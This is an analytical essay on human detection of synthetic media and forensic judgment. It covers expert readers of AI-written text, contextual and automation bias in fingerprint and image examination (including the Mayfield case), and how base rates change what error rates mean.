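The strongest evidence that people can become expert at detecting synthetic media comes from text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five freelancers to judge whether each of 60 articles was machine-written, as half were. Four of the freelancers rarely used language models for writing and did little better than guessing. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and made almost no mistakes. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth's, and they also did very well.

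On those first 60 articles, the five frequent users caught 92.7% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human-written ones, for a d′ of about 3.3. The other four readers caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about 52%, yet were nearly as confident. The researchers gave the frequent users no training or feedback. These readers had probably taught themselves, because daily use of a model provides many examples of text that the user knows is machine-written. A claims handler's work does not provide many examples with known answers.

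The five went on to judge 240 more articles, including some from models they knew less well. The share of machine-written articles that each reader caught varied by model:

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro | o1-pro with disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 90% | 87% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

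To create the disguised articles, Russell and colleagues paid the readers to list the clues they used, then told OpenAI's o1-pro to avoid those clues. Four of the five readers still caught at least 87% of these articles. But Reader 3, who had relied on slang and contractions as signs of a human author, missed every one. Reader 2 relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses and had never used Claude. In the Claude test, this reader missed a fifth of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written ones.

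The majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles because the readers relied on different clues. One noticed that the models kept naming people Emily or Sarah, another judged how natural the quotations sounded, and another considered whether the details served the story. Individually, the readers caught an average of 87% of machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 6% of human-written ones. A teacher or editor who consults one such reader can expect accuracy closer to those individual rates than to the group's, and can't know in advance whether that reader will perform like Reader 3.

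Five selected readers also can't represent everyone who uses ChatGPT at work. The human articles came from professional American publications, so the false-alarm rate may differ for student essays or for people writing in a second language. All the models date from 2024. Most of the readers could cope with one new model, o1-pro, but that doesn't show they would do as well after two more years of releases.

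### Which skills carry over, and who has tested the professionals?

Familiarity with a generator's output seems to help people detect new items from that generator, and sometimes from others. Familiarity with genuine material may help too, as it did for Spanish listeners judging Spanish. This benefit should last longer, since real Spanish doesn't change when a company updates its cloning software, but it shrinks as clones get closer to real speech.

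Skill at identifying people in pictures carries over much less reliably to detecting synthetic media. Super-recognizers had an advantage with still faces but no clear advantage with videos. Among the intelligence analysts, those with forensic experience had higher starting scores, but the groups were small, and even the experienced analysts did no better than the public had on similar images. An employer choosing people to screen images would learn more from testing them on current fakes than from their job titles.

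Professional media examiners rely on more than their eyes, so a test without original files or specialist software would leave out much of what they are trained to do. A study comparable to the FBI-Noblis fingerprint test would therefore give many practising examiners files that the researchers know to be real or synthetic, let them use their usual tools and answer "inconclusive", and report each examiner's false positives and false negatives.

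The published tests of related professionals are much smaller or measure something narrower. The intelligence analysts made 2,544 judgments, but they weren't media examiners and worked by eye. *Decoding deception* compared specialists in facial image comparison with novices, but used only 11 videos. Five were deepfakes, so each one missed raises a person's miss rate by 20 percentage points.

In their review of earlier research, Kamali and colleagues found few tests of training on professionals and cite no study of media examiners on the scale of the fingerprint tests. Such a study may exist, but it has not become a standard reference as the FBI-Noblis study has for fingerprints. Any such study would go out of date sooner than a fingerprint study, because researchers would need new synthetic files whenever the generators changed.

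## Does knowing the story behind the evidence bias both kinds of judgment?

Yes, but the best-known experiments on examiners were very small, and those on synthetic media have mostly tested students and online volunteers. Some fingerprint examiners reversed their own earlier conclusions after hearing a misleading story about the prints. People who saw an image in a suspicious-looking post were more likely to call it fake, whether or not it was. Psychologists call this contextual bias, which occurs when case information irrelevant to the sample itself affects a judgment. Studies in both fields have also found evidence of automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants.

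### How the FBI matched the wrong man

The fullest account of the Mayfield case is *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Office of the Inspector General, the Department of Justice's internal watchdog.

After the train bombings of 11 March 2004, Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. An FBI examiner searched for one of the prints in the bureau's database, which returned 20 candidates, including Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland. On 19 March, after a detailed comparison, the examiner concluded that the print was Mayfield's. A second examiner, who knew of that conclusion, verified it, and a unit chief agreed.

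Agents put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. They learned that he was a Muslim, that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, and that he had contacts with suspected terrorists, but they found nothing linking him to Madrid. On 13 April the FBI heard that the Spanish police's comparison was negative. Two days later, without asking for the reasons, FBI examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". One of them went to Madrid on 21 April to explain the match.

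In early May, reporters began asking about an American suspect. The FBI worried that Mayfield would flee or destroy evidence, and on 6 May it arrested him as a material witness, someone a court can hold because his testimony may matter to a case. On 19 May, an independent, court-appointed expert agreed with the FBI that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield went home on 20 May, and the FBI withdrew its identification four days later.

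The Office of the Inspector General found that the error began with a rare coincidence. Ten features of the print on the bag matched both men's fingerprints in position, direction and the number of ridges between them. The database contained an exceptionally similar print but none of Daoud's.

The examiners then began to reason backwards, using features they saw in Mayfield's clear print to "find" the same features in murky parts of the print from the bag. By the end they believed at least 15 points agreed, enough to meet the 12-point minimum that Spain and several other countries used. The upper left of the bag print didn't fit Mayfield at all. They explained it as a separate touch, perhaps by another finger, although the ridges continued across the gap as they would in a single touch.

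This circular reasoning is a bias, but not contextual bias in the usual sense. The examiners were misled by the known print itself, which they had to look at to do their job.

The Office found that the examiners didn't know Mayfield's religion when they made the match, and nothing in the records they had would have revealed it. Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006), by contrast, mention the FBI's identification of "a Muslim as the Madrid bomber" as an error made within an extraneous context.

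The examiners did know about Mayfield's religion and his clients by the time the Spanish result arrived. One examiner admitted that if the print had been matched to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American washing machine advertisements, the laboratory might have rechecked the match more sceptically and caught the error. The Office concluded that the laboratory failed to recheck mainly because the prints were so similar and it was overconfident in its examiners, but that what they knew about Mayfield had contributed. Contextual bias probably didn't cause the false match, but it helped keep an innocent man under suspicion.

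It is harder to say whether the second examiner was swayed by knowing the first one's answer. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found no compelling evidence of this, partly because the court's expert had no FBI colleague to please and still reached the same conclusion. That argument is weak, because the court had appointed the expert to review the FBI's identification, so the expert already knew what the FBI had concluded. The Office's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), listed bias in verification among the factors that hadn't clearly contributed to the error but could still cause future ones.

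### Examiners who changed their minds

Dror and Charlton's *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006) describes the most famous experiment on contextual bias. Six fingerprint experts each examined eight sets of prints that they had judged before but believed were from new cases. For four of the sets, each expert also received false information, such as that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

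Researchers often cite the result as 17% of earlier judgments changing. That figure covers only the trials with a misleading story:

| | Trials | Changed judgments |
|---|---|---|
| With a misleading story | 24 | 4 (17%) |
| Without a story | 24 | 2 (8%) |

The experts changed four judgments when they had a story and two when they didn't, but these numbers are very small. If the story had made no difference, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least four of the six changes came with a story. Examiners in the FBI-Noblis retest also changed roughly 10% of their definite conclusions without any story. The Scotsman reported that the biasing context had led four of the six experts to change their minds, one of them three times, but those six changes include the two made without a story.

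The companion experiment by Dror, Charlton and Peron was even smaller but is more convincing. They showed each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched years earlier, and said it was the pair the FBI had mistakenly matched in the Mayfield case. The Psychologist, a British psychology magazine, reported that only one examiner still declared a match, three said the prints didn't match, and one couldn't decide.

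If these five examiners had been as consistent as those in the FBI-Noblis retest, the chance of four or more changing their conclusions would have been less than one in a thousand. Three of the four who changed went from match to non-match, whereas changes in the retest were mostly to "inconclusive". The test was extreme, though, because few examiners in casework are told that they are looking at a famous mistake. It shows that a strong enough story can reverse an expert's conclusion, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary police briefing does so.

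Examiners of digital evidence are closer to the people who would analyse a suspected deepfake for a court. Sunde and Dror gave 53 of them the same disk with different case stories. According to *GenAI Mirage* (Casu, Guarnera and colleagues, 2023), the study showed that such information can skew what examiners observe and how they interpret it, and that experts reach inconsistent conclusions from identical data. If examiners who hear the same story also disagree, some of the difference between the story groups may reflect that disagreement rather than the stories, especially because 53 people divided among several stories make small groups.

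Casu and colleagues also describe a murder case in which a technical adviser had to determine whether surveillance footage showed a passenger in a car. The adviser saw a face in the passenger seat. The researchers showed the most doubtful frames to 15 students and asked only what they saw. Just 2 of the 165 answers described a face with certainty. Expecting a passenger may well have helped the adviser see one in a reflection. But the students had no reason to look for a face, and an adviser who knows where to look might notice something real that they missed.

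Many experiments on forensic bias can be criticized for having too few participants, having no control group, or not measuring whether the story made examiners less accurate. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, give the usual reply that if examiners reach different judgments of the same evidence, at least one must be wrong, so anything that makes them differ raises the risk of error. They also point to similar effects in toxicology, anthropology and bloodstain analysis, and to a study in which DNA analysts interpreted a mixed sample differently when they knew one suspect had accepted a plea bargain.

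The reply is good but incomplete. Similar results in many fields are unlikely to all be flukes, but examiners also change their minds without any story, so a study with no control group can't show how much of the change the story caused. The size of the effect also depends on the samples, so a single percentage for how biased examiners are would mean little. Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which context had more influence on difficult fingerprints, incomplete bitemarks and unclear lie-detector charts than on clear ones.

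### Rankings and scores from machines

Some experts who reviewed the Mayfield case blamed excessive faith in the database software. The Office of the Inspector General disagreed, because the same examiner had searched for at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match.

A 2012 experiment by Dror and colleagues, which Stewart and Kukucka describe, provides better evidence of automation bias. The researchers ran real database searches but shuffled the results before giving them to fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

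Stewart and Kukucka tested for both biases in face recognition, with 149 American adults who weren't professional examiners. For each of two crimes, participants compared a surveillance image of the criminal with three faces that software had supposedly found. The faces came with randomly assigned similarity scores for one crime and randomly assigned facts about the men's pasts for the other. All the candidates were presumably innocent, so the right answer was always "none of them".

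| Detail next to the face | Rated similarity (1 to 7) | Share of wrong identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| Served in the military | 3.14 | 22.6% |
| In prison when the crime occurred | 3.22 | 26.2% |

A high score made participants rate a face as more similar to the criminal but didn't make them more likely to identify it. A criminal record raised the similarity rating only slightly but roughly doubled the chance that participants would identify the man who had it. The researchers conclude that both kinds of bias impeded identification, but the identification results support this only for the criminal record.

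The comparison between scores and stories is also confounded by race, because all the faces with scores were white and all the faces with life stories were black. Most participants were white and may have found the task with black faces harder. Attention was also poor, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had just seen. That may explain why 22 people identified a man even though the screen showed that he had been in prison at the time.

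Because the criminal was never among the candidates, the experiment can't show whether the details reduced participants' sensitivity (d′) or only shifted their criterion (c). The results could have been the same if participants distinguished faces equally well but needed less evidence to accuse a man with a record.

### Images in suspicious posts

In *The Impact of Contextual Information in Social Media Posts* (Heikkilä, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Turku, 73 cybersecurity students judged 20 images, half of them synthetic. They saw each image three times in a row, first on its own, then in an invented social media post, and then in the same post with a label stating the poster's intent, such as "Advertisement" or "Humor". Each post included a caption, comments, a date and the account's follower numbers. Half of the real images and half of the synthetic ones appeared in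 trustworthy-looking posts, and the rest in suspicious-looking ones.

Accuracy fell from 65.1% for images on their own to 60.8% for images in posts, and the label made no difference. The averages in the thesis imply these rates, with the two kinds of post combined:

| | Image alone | Image in a post |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images caught | 59.6% | 63.2% |
| Real images called synthetic | 29.3% | 41.6% |
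| d′ | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| c | 0.15 | −0.06 |

On this reading, the posts seem to have made the students more inclined to answer "synthetic" and worse at telling the two kinds of image apart. The first change is probably real, but the second may be a product of the study's design.

Suppose a judge with a d′ of 1 and no bias catches 69% of synthetic images and wrongly rejects 31% of real ones. The judge then starts demanding less evidence of fakery in suspicious posts and more in trustworthy ones, moving the cutoff by one unit of d′ each way. In suspicious posts, the judge now catches 93% of fakes and rejects 69% of real images. In trustworthy posts, the figures are 31% and 7%. Within each kind of post, d′ is still 1. But if real and fake images are each split evenly between the two kinds of post, the judge catches 62% of fakes and rejects 38% of real images overall, which gives a d′ of only about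 0.6. The judge appears much less perceptive, even though their ability to tell real images from fakes hasn't changed.

Heikkilä's detailed results fit this explanation. Suspicious posts raised the students' accuracy on synthetic images and lowered it on real ones, as a lower cutoff would. Trustworthy posts made no clear difference, although accuracy on synthetic images fell slightly.

Some of the change may have had other causes. Every student saw the image alone before seeing it in the post, and no group saw it twice without a post. The students answered 228 questions, which took most of them about an hour, and some reported fatigue. Five admitted using AI tools or search engines on one image, against the instructions.

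The posts made the students more confident even as their accuracy fell. Overall, more confident students were no more accurate than the others, with a correlation of −0.05.

Their explanations show that they treated details of the post as evidence about the picture. Several found a link or hashtag suspicious and concluded that the image was synthetic. One noticed that a caption contained the kind of dash that language models often use. Heikkilä had indeed written the captions with ChatGPT's help, but had done so for both real and synthetic images, so the dash was not evidence of whether the image was synthetic.

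### Trust cues that made little difference to listeners

The clearest negative result comes from a study of speech. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) played 20 clips to 47 native English speakers from the United States. Five clips were genuine, five were fully synthetic, and ten mixed the two. Listeners acted as moderators for an imaginary social media platform and marked any part that sounded artificial.

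The researchers varied three cues. They told some listeners that the audio came from a groundbreaking new technology, and others that someone was using it to attack the platform. Before each clip, some listeners saw pleasant pictures and others saw unpleasant ones. A random half of the clips carried the words "This originates from a verified source", regardless of whether the speech was genuine.

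None of the cues reliably affected how much synthetic speech listeners detected. Listeners did poorly in every condition, marking 19% of the synthetic speech and 7% of the genuine speech as synthetic, with an average d′ of 0.43. The cues did change how listeners worked; for example, they spent about half a minute less on clips labeled "verified source" but more often removed a marker they had placed.

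Erscoi and Kinnunen's results are too imprecise to rule out a useful or harmful effect. Listeners who had heard about an attack marked about 2 percentage points less of the synthetic speech than those who had heard about a new technology, with a margin of error from roughly 11 points less to 8 points more. Listeners marked an estimated 3 points more in clips without the "verified source" label than in clips with it, with a margin from 1 point less to 7 points more. A gain or loss of 7 points would matter when people catch only a fifth of synthetic speech.

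Participants also knew that some of the speech might be artificial and had as much time as they wanted to search for it. Erscoi and Kinnunen acknowledge that this suspicion probably reduced the effect of the cues. Someone who answers a call from a "verified" caller isn't searching for artificial speech, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such labels would lower people's guard in ordinary life.

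The Turku students also knew they were looking for fakes, yet context affected them. One possible reason is that a post contains many details that can look wrong, while a one-line label gives viewers nothing to inspect. Another is that the students first judged each image without the post, so they could notice when they changed their minds. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which explanation is right.

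### General suspicion and advice from algorithms

People who look at pictures online increasingly have some reason to suspect that the pictures are synthetic, whereas fingerprint examiners have no reason to suspect that every print they see is a forgery. Casu and colleagues coined the term "impostor bias" for a tendency to doubt real media because fakes are so common. Their 2023 paper proposed this bias but did not measure it. They defined it as an assumption that people make before they look at the content, so it should appear as a shift in criterion towards answering "synthetic".

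In a later study, *A (Mid)Journey Through Reality*, Casu and colleagues tested 746 people with five different questionnaires. Accuracy ranged from 47.0% to 55.5%, close to guessing. The researchers conclude that impostor bias exists because participants consistently had more doubts about AI-generated images, but this finding doesn't support their conclusion. Impostor bias, as first defined, is excessive doubt about real images. People who doubt synthetic images more than real ones are showing a slight ability to tell them apart, which is what the test is meant to measure. Evidence of impostor bias would be that people who had heard more about AI were more likely to judge the same real images to be fake.

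The study is more useful on automation bias. Participants often changed their answers after seeing an algorithm's suggestion. According to IPLab, the researchers' laboratory, they did so even when the suggestion was wrong. Men were more easily influenced than women in all five questionnaires, by a small to moderate amount. Following an algorithm becomes a bias when people can't tell good advice from bad and follow both. Otherwise it can be reasonable, since a person who is right half the time would do well to defer to a good detector.

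Two other studies come closer to measuring unwarranted doubt. *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which every face was real, yet most participants confidently called many of them fake. Their answers depended strongly on how attractive and trustworthy a face looked. De Winter and colleagues (2025) found that engineering students tended to dismiss real designs as AI-generated if they looked futuristic.

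Both results show that people reject real pictures for bad reasons, but neither shows that public awareness of AI is the cause, because anyone taking a test about fake faces will expect some fakes. The strongest sign of a general change is still the fall in accuracy on genuine speech between the 2021 and 2026 listening tests, though different recordings may explain part of that fall.

### When context is evidence

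Suppose a grandmother gets a call from someone who sounds like her grandson and says he has been arrested and needs gift cards to pay his bail. The request is strong evidence of fraud, because courts don't accept gift cards. But a human impostor could make the same request, and it doesn't affect how the recording sounds. An analyst judging whether the recording contains signs of voice cloning should therefore ignore the request.

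The request is somewhat relevant to whether the voice is synthetic, though. If fraudsters use cloned voices more often than honest callers do, anything that suggests fraud also makes cloning somewhat more likely. The reason for keeping it from the analyst is that somebody else will count it as evidence anyway.

Suppose a bank investigator thinks a request for gift cards raises the odds of fraud tenfold. She sends the recording to an analyst, who finds no evidence either way in the audio but reports that the voice is probably a clone because he has heard about the gift cards. The investigator believes such a report raises the odds fourfold, so she concludes that they have risen fortyfold. They should have risen only tenfold, because the analyst's report was based only on the gift cards, which she had already counted.

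Stewart and Kukucka warn about the same double counting in forensic work. They call some examiners' argument that case information can improve accuracy "dangerously misguided", because a court assumes that a fingerprint examiner's opinion rests on the fingerprints. If the examiner relied on a confession, the court counts the confession twice, even if the examiner was right.

This argument is persuasive for an expert whose opinion others will combine with the rest of the evidence, but it doesn't apply to somebody who makes the whole decision alone. The grandmother has no investigator to weigh the gift cards for her, so she should use everything she knows. A claims handler is in between, because the claimant's history of suspicious claims is relevant to whether to pay, but if the handler also lets it influence their judgment of the shadows in the photograph, the file will appear to contain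 two grounds for refusal when there is only one.

Some information from outside an image is relevant to judging whether it is real. Many of the Turku students trusted images in older posts because they thought nobody could have made such a convincing fake at the time. If the date is genuine, that reasoning is sound, and an analyst should use it. The Chinese clothes seller also used relevant knowledge, since she knew what her own garment looked like. An account's follower count is at best an indirect clue, which helps only if small accounts post more synthetic images.

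Heikkilä suggests that attending to context could improve detection in real life, where the context is authentic. The experiment can't confirm this because Heikkilä decided which images appeared in suspicious posts. The results show that students used the context, but not whether suspicious posts outside the experiment contain more fakes. Relevant knowledge can also be wrong. Some students recognised a Burberry scarf in a real image but thought the logo on the earrings was not Burberry's, and called the picture synthetic. Burberry had made that version of the logo for a special event.

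### Which biases carry over?

There is experimental evidence of contextual bias in both fields, but the fingerprint studies tested professionals, while the Turku experiment tested students. Stewart and Kukucka cite only one study that directly compared experts with novices. In that study, misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators and undergraduates equally at a mock crime scene. This suggests, but does not establish, that professional image analysts would be open to the same influence.

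Even if a story shifted everyone's cutoff by the same amount, the harm would differ between the two fields. Fingerprint examiners in the FBI-Noblis study declared a false match on about 0.15% of nonmated pairs. If a suggestive story lowered their cutoff by half a unit of d′, the same bell curves would put the new rate at about 0.7%. The untrained people who judged photographs of damaged goods called 35.8% of the real ones synthetic, and an equal shift would raise that to about 55%. The examiners' rate would rise more in proportion, nearly fivefold, but most innocent suspects would still be safe. In the photograph case, most honest claimants would face an accusation of fraud. The calculation applies to an average pair of prints. With a very close lookalike, such as Mayfield's, an examiner may already be near the cutoff, so a small shift could produce a false match.

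Automation bias also appears in both fields. Examiners favoured prints at the top of a shuffled list, and ordinary people adopted wrong suggestions about images. But random scores for faces changed only how similar people thought the faces were, not whom they identified, so a person who sees a detector's answer may not always follow it.

It is only an assumption that the circular reasoning in the Mayfield case also occurs when people judge synthetic media. That reasoning requires a clear reference sample whose features the examiner can read into an unclear one, and most people who judge a single photograph have no such sample. They could still do something similar if they decide early that a picture is synthetic and then find flaws to match. Several Turku students counted two strings on a guitar in a real photograph and took this as proof that it was fake, while another realised that the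 missing strings were vibrating. Their accounts don't show whether they suspected a fake before or after they noticed the strings. Researchers could test whether suspicion affects the flaws people find by asking them to list flaws before or after hearing that an image is fake.

Impostor bias has no close equivalent in fingerprint work, so we can't learn about it from the examiners' record. None of these experiments varied the viewer's politics either, so they don't show whether people call a recording fake more readily when it embarrasses their own side, though this seems plausible. The examiners' record doesn't help with that question, because fingerprint examiners seldom have a comparable stake in the answer.

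## What do base rates do to an error rate, and who knows them?

When few items are synthetic, most of the items that people call synthetic are genuine. The untrained people who judged photographs of damaged goods wrongly rejected 36% of the real ones. If only 1 photograph in 100 were synthetic, about 98% of their "synthetic" verdicts would be wrong. That share depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of items that are synthetic. Researchers choose the base rate when they design a test, but fingerprint examiners and claims handlers seldom know the base rate in their own work.

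### From an error rate to the chance of being wrong

Call the base rate b, the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f. A share bh of all items are synthetic and get the verdict "synthetic". A share (1 − b)f are genuine and get the same verdict. The probability P that an item called synthetic really is synthetic is therefore

P = bh / [bh + (1 − b)f]

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence.

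Tan and colleagues' participants had a hit rate of 0.654 and a false-alarm rate of 0.358. If they judged 10,000 photographs at those rates, and 100 were synthetic, they would flag as synthetic about 65 of the synthetic photographs and 3,544 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 1.8% of the 3,609 flagged photographs would be synthetic.

| Base rate | Chance that a photograph called synthetic is synthetic | Chance that a photograph called real is synthetic |
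|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 17% | 6% |
| 50% | 65% | 35% |

With these error rates, a "synthetic" verdict is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about 35% of the photographs are synthetic. Below that point, a handler who called every photograph real would be right more often than the participants. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point using a disease that affects 1% of people. A doctor who tells every patient they are healthy is 99% accurate but has no diagnostic ability.

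### How much a verdict should change your mind

The formula is simpler in odds. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99 that an item is synthetic. A "synthetic" verdict multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that verdict for a synthetic item divided by its probability for a genuine one. Here the ratio is h ÷ f, or 0.654 ÷ 0.358, about 1.8, so the odds become about 1.8 to 99. A ratio of 1 would mean the verdict carried no information.

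In the 2011 FBI-Noblis fingerprint study, examiners made identifications in 3,663 of 5,969 mated comparisons (61.4%) and 6 of 4,083 nonmated ones (0.147%), a ratio of about 420. By the same calculation, 99.8% of identifications would be right if half of all comparisons were mated, 98% if a tenth were, and 81% if one in a hundred were.

The figure of 420 is based on six false matches, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 200 to 1,200.

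How strongly a match counts as evidence also depends on which answers examiners may give. Robson and colleagues gave 44 fingerprint experts and 44 novices the same very difficult pairs, with limited time and without the experts' usual tools. Nobody could answer "inconclusive", since every point on the rating scale counted as "same" or "different". Experts declared a match on 77% of mated pairs and 12% of nonmated ones, a ratio of 6.5. Novices did so on 70% and 52%, a ratio of 1.3. The experts were clearly better, but their matches were much weaker evidence than those in the FBI-Noblis study, probably in part because examiners in that study could set doubtful prints aside.

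An average ratio also hides large differences between pairs. Busey and Coon (2023), in *Not all identification conclusions are equal*, estimated a ratio for each of 60 pairs from the spread of examiners' answers. On one mated pair, 28 of 46 examiners using the traditional three-answer scale declared an identification, 15 answered "inconclusive" and 3 excluded it. Its estimated ratio was about 8. Examiners were unanimous on another pair, whose estimated ratio was about 118,000. If two examiners in one laboratory agreed on an identification for the first pair, a court would hear "identification" for both pairs. The highest ratios are less certain than the ranking of the pairs, because they come from a fitted curve and 60 pairs are too few to directly measure errors that happen once in 100,000 comparisons.

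Verdicts on photographs vary much less, and they are all weak. Tan and colleagues' figures give a ratio of 2.6 for pictures from the easiest generator to detect and less than 1.4 for those from the hardest. By subject, the ratio is about 2.4 for product defects and 1.4 for receipts. The five frequent ChatGPT users who judged articles did better, with a ratio of about 28 in their first test. But if 1 article in 100 were machine-written, only about 22% of the articles they flagged would be machine-written.

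### Two rates that are easy to confuse

A false-match rate is the share of nonmated pairs that examiners call a match. A jury that has just heard about a match needs a different number, the share of declared matches that are wrong. The National Institute of Justice mixed up the two in its summary of the FBI-Noblis study. It gave the published rates of 0.1% and 7.5% correctly, then explained that examiners were wrong once in every 1,000 times they declared a match, and nearly 8 times in every 100 they declared an exclusion. The counts give these figures:

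| Error | As a share of pairs | As a share of conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| False match | 6 of 4,083 nonmated pairs (0.15%) | 6 of 3,669 identifications (0.16%) |
| Missed match | 450 of 5,969 mated pairs (7.5%) | 450 of 4,072 exclusions (11.1%) |

The mix-up makes almost no difference for identifications, but only because the study happened to contain about as many nonmated comparisons as identifications. For exclusions, the true figure is 11 in 100, not 8.

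The share of identifications that are wrong depends on how many of the compared pairs are mated, even if the false-match rate stays the same. With the 0.15% false-match rate of the examiners in the 2011 study, if 20% of the comparisons were mated, as in the design of the fingerprint study published in 2025, they would be wrong in about 1% of their identifications and 2% of their exclusions. If 1% were mated, they would be wrong in 19% of their identifications.

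Courts don't always make this mistake. Soon after the study came out, the judge in a case about a bombing at the San Diego federal courthouse admitted fingerprint evidence and correctly described six errors among 4,083 comparisons of prints that didn't match. But in a 2019 firearms case, another court wrote that an examiner may wrongly declare a match "once out of every 46 examinations". Read literally, that is yet another rate, because "examinations" would include those in which the gun was the source.

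Busey and Coon argue that the word "identification" can lead to the same confusion. An examiner who uses it states who left the print, but the comparison alone can only show how much better the marks fit one explanation than another. Concluding who left the print also requires assuming a base rate, which Busey and Coon think the judge or jury should do.

### The unknown mix of pairs in casework

Examiners in a black-box study, like people who judge synthetic media, usually don't know the base rate, though the study's designers do. In the 2011 study, the number of mated pairs ranged from 51 to 74 per examiner, out of about 100. To and Cuellar note that the designers of the later study didn't reveal the split.

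In casework, nobody knows for certain which pairs of prints came from the same person, so nobody can count the mated pairs. Ulery and colleagues say the share of mated pairs varies substantially with the agency, the type of case and how the candidates were chosen. If detectives already have good reason to suspect a man, his prints will often match. If a database search returns 20 candidates, at least 19 are the wrong person.

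Researchers disagree about whether examiners usually see more matching or nonmatching pairs. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, think examiners probably see matching pairs much more often, though they accept that nobody can know the true rates. Ulery and colleagues report that many laboratories don't verify exclusions, partly because there are so many of them. This suggests that nonmatching pairs are common, at least in those laboratories.

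The difference affects how far to trust a match. If 1,000 database searches each return 20 candidates, and the right person is on half of the lists, examiners face 500 mated pairs and 19,500 nonmated ones. At the 2011 rates, they would declare about 307 correct matches and 29 false ones, so roughly 1 match in 12 would be wrong. This estimate is too high for most laboratories, because the study used unusually similar nonmated pairs, whereas candidates far down a list are easier to exclude. A second examiner would also catch some of the errors. Still, a far smaller share of the same examiners' matches would be wrong if they compared only the prints of well-chosen suspects.

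The base rate also helps to decide who is probably right when two examiners disagree. In the 2011 data, examiners who both reached a conclusion contradicted each other on 7.7% of mated pairs and 0.23% of nonmated ones. Because contradictions are about 33 times as common on mated pairs, Ulery and colleagues conclude that the exclusion is usually the mistake. They make an exception for streams in which nearly all pairs are nonmated. The Mayfield comparison came from such a stream, a list of 20 database candidates. If 1 pair in 40 on lists like that is mated, the Spanish exclusion was more likely to be right than the FBI's match, before anyone looked at the prints again.

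A laboratory could estimate its own base rate from its records. If a share q of its comparisons end in an identification, then q = bh + (1 − b)f, which rearranges to

b = (q − f) / (h − f)

At the 2011 rates, if a laboratory declared a match in 20% of its comparisons, mated pairs would make up about 32% of those comparisons. This estimate depends on the laboratory's examiners and prints resembling those in the study. If its examiners identified 75% of mated pairs instead of 61%, the estimate would fall to about 27%.

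### Tests that look like real cases

Since 2015, staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas have made up cases and sent them through the normal workflow, so that analysts don't know they are being tested. Ulery and colleagues doubted that laboratories handling physical evidence could do this.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that analysts had completed 901 such cases by the end of 2018, all satisfactorily. They recognised 51 as tests, some because the handwriting on the submission form was too neat for a police officer. Fingerprint examiners completed 107 comparison cases and recognised one as a test. A perfect record over 107 cases is encouraging, but examiners with a true error rate of 2% would still achieve it about one time in nine. Analysts of audio and video, whose work is closest to judging synthetic media, had completed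 only four cases.

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that Houston's firearms examiners also made no unsatisfactory determinations, out of 570 in 51 blind cases. But when the true answer was either "same gun" or "different gun", the examiners called 40.3% of comparisons inconclusive. So knowing that they are being scored isn't the only reason examiners often answer "inconclusive".

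Blind tests give better estimates of error rates than open tests, because examiners approach them with their everyday habits and expectations. But blind tests don't show the base rate in casework, since the staff who create the test cases decide how many contain a match.

### How much of what people see is synthetic?

News verification has some of the clearest published counts. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) collects monthly figures from fact-checking organisations. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) reports that 32 organisations in the European Union and Norway published 1,361 fact-checks in June 2026. Of these, 210 (15%) concerned content made or manipulated with AI, four percentage points more than in May. EDMO thinks a trend for AI-generated videos of football fans likely caused the increase. An earlier EDMO brief (2026) reports that 252 of 1,605 fact-checks in December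 2025 concerned such content (16%), a record at the time.

The *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) from ImageWhisperer, a verification site, found AI in 94 of 379 fact-checked claims worldwide in May 2026, or 25%, compared with about 11% in EDMO's count for the same month. ImageWhisperer's figures imply that its own share was about 34% a month earlier. Its sample is smaller and its methods are less clear, so EDMO's count is the better guide for Europe, but neither gives a stable base rate for Bayes' rule.

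Both counts describe published fact-checks, which are a small and unusual part of what people see. Fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading and look doubtful, and they have less reason to write about a picture that turns out to be genuine. They can count only the AI content they recognise. A newer report, EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026), lists AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet among the five most widespread false stories of September. The ranking shows that such content spreads widely, but not how many flood pictures were synthetic.

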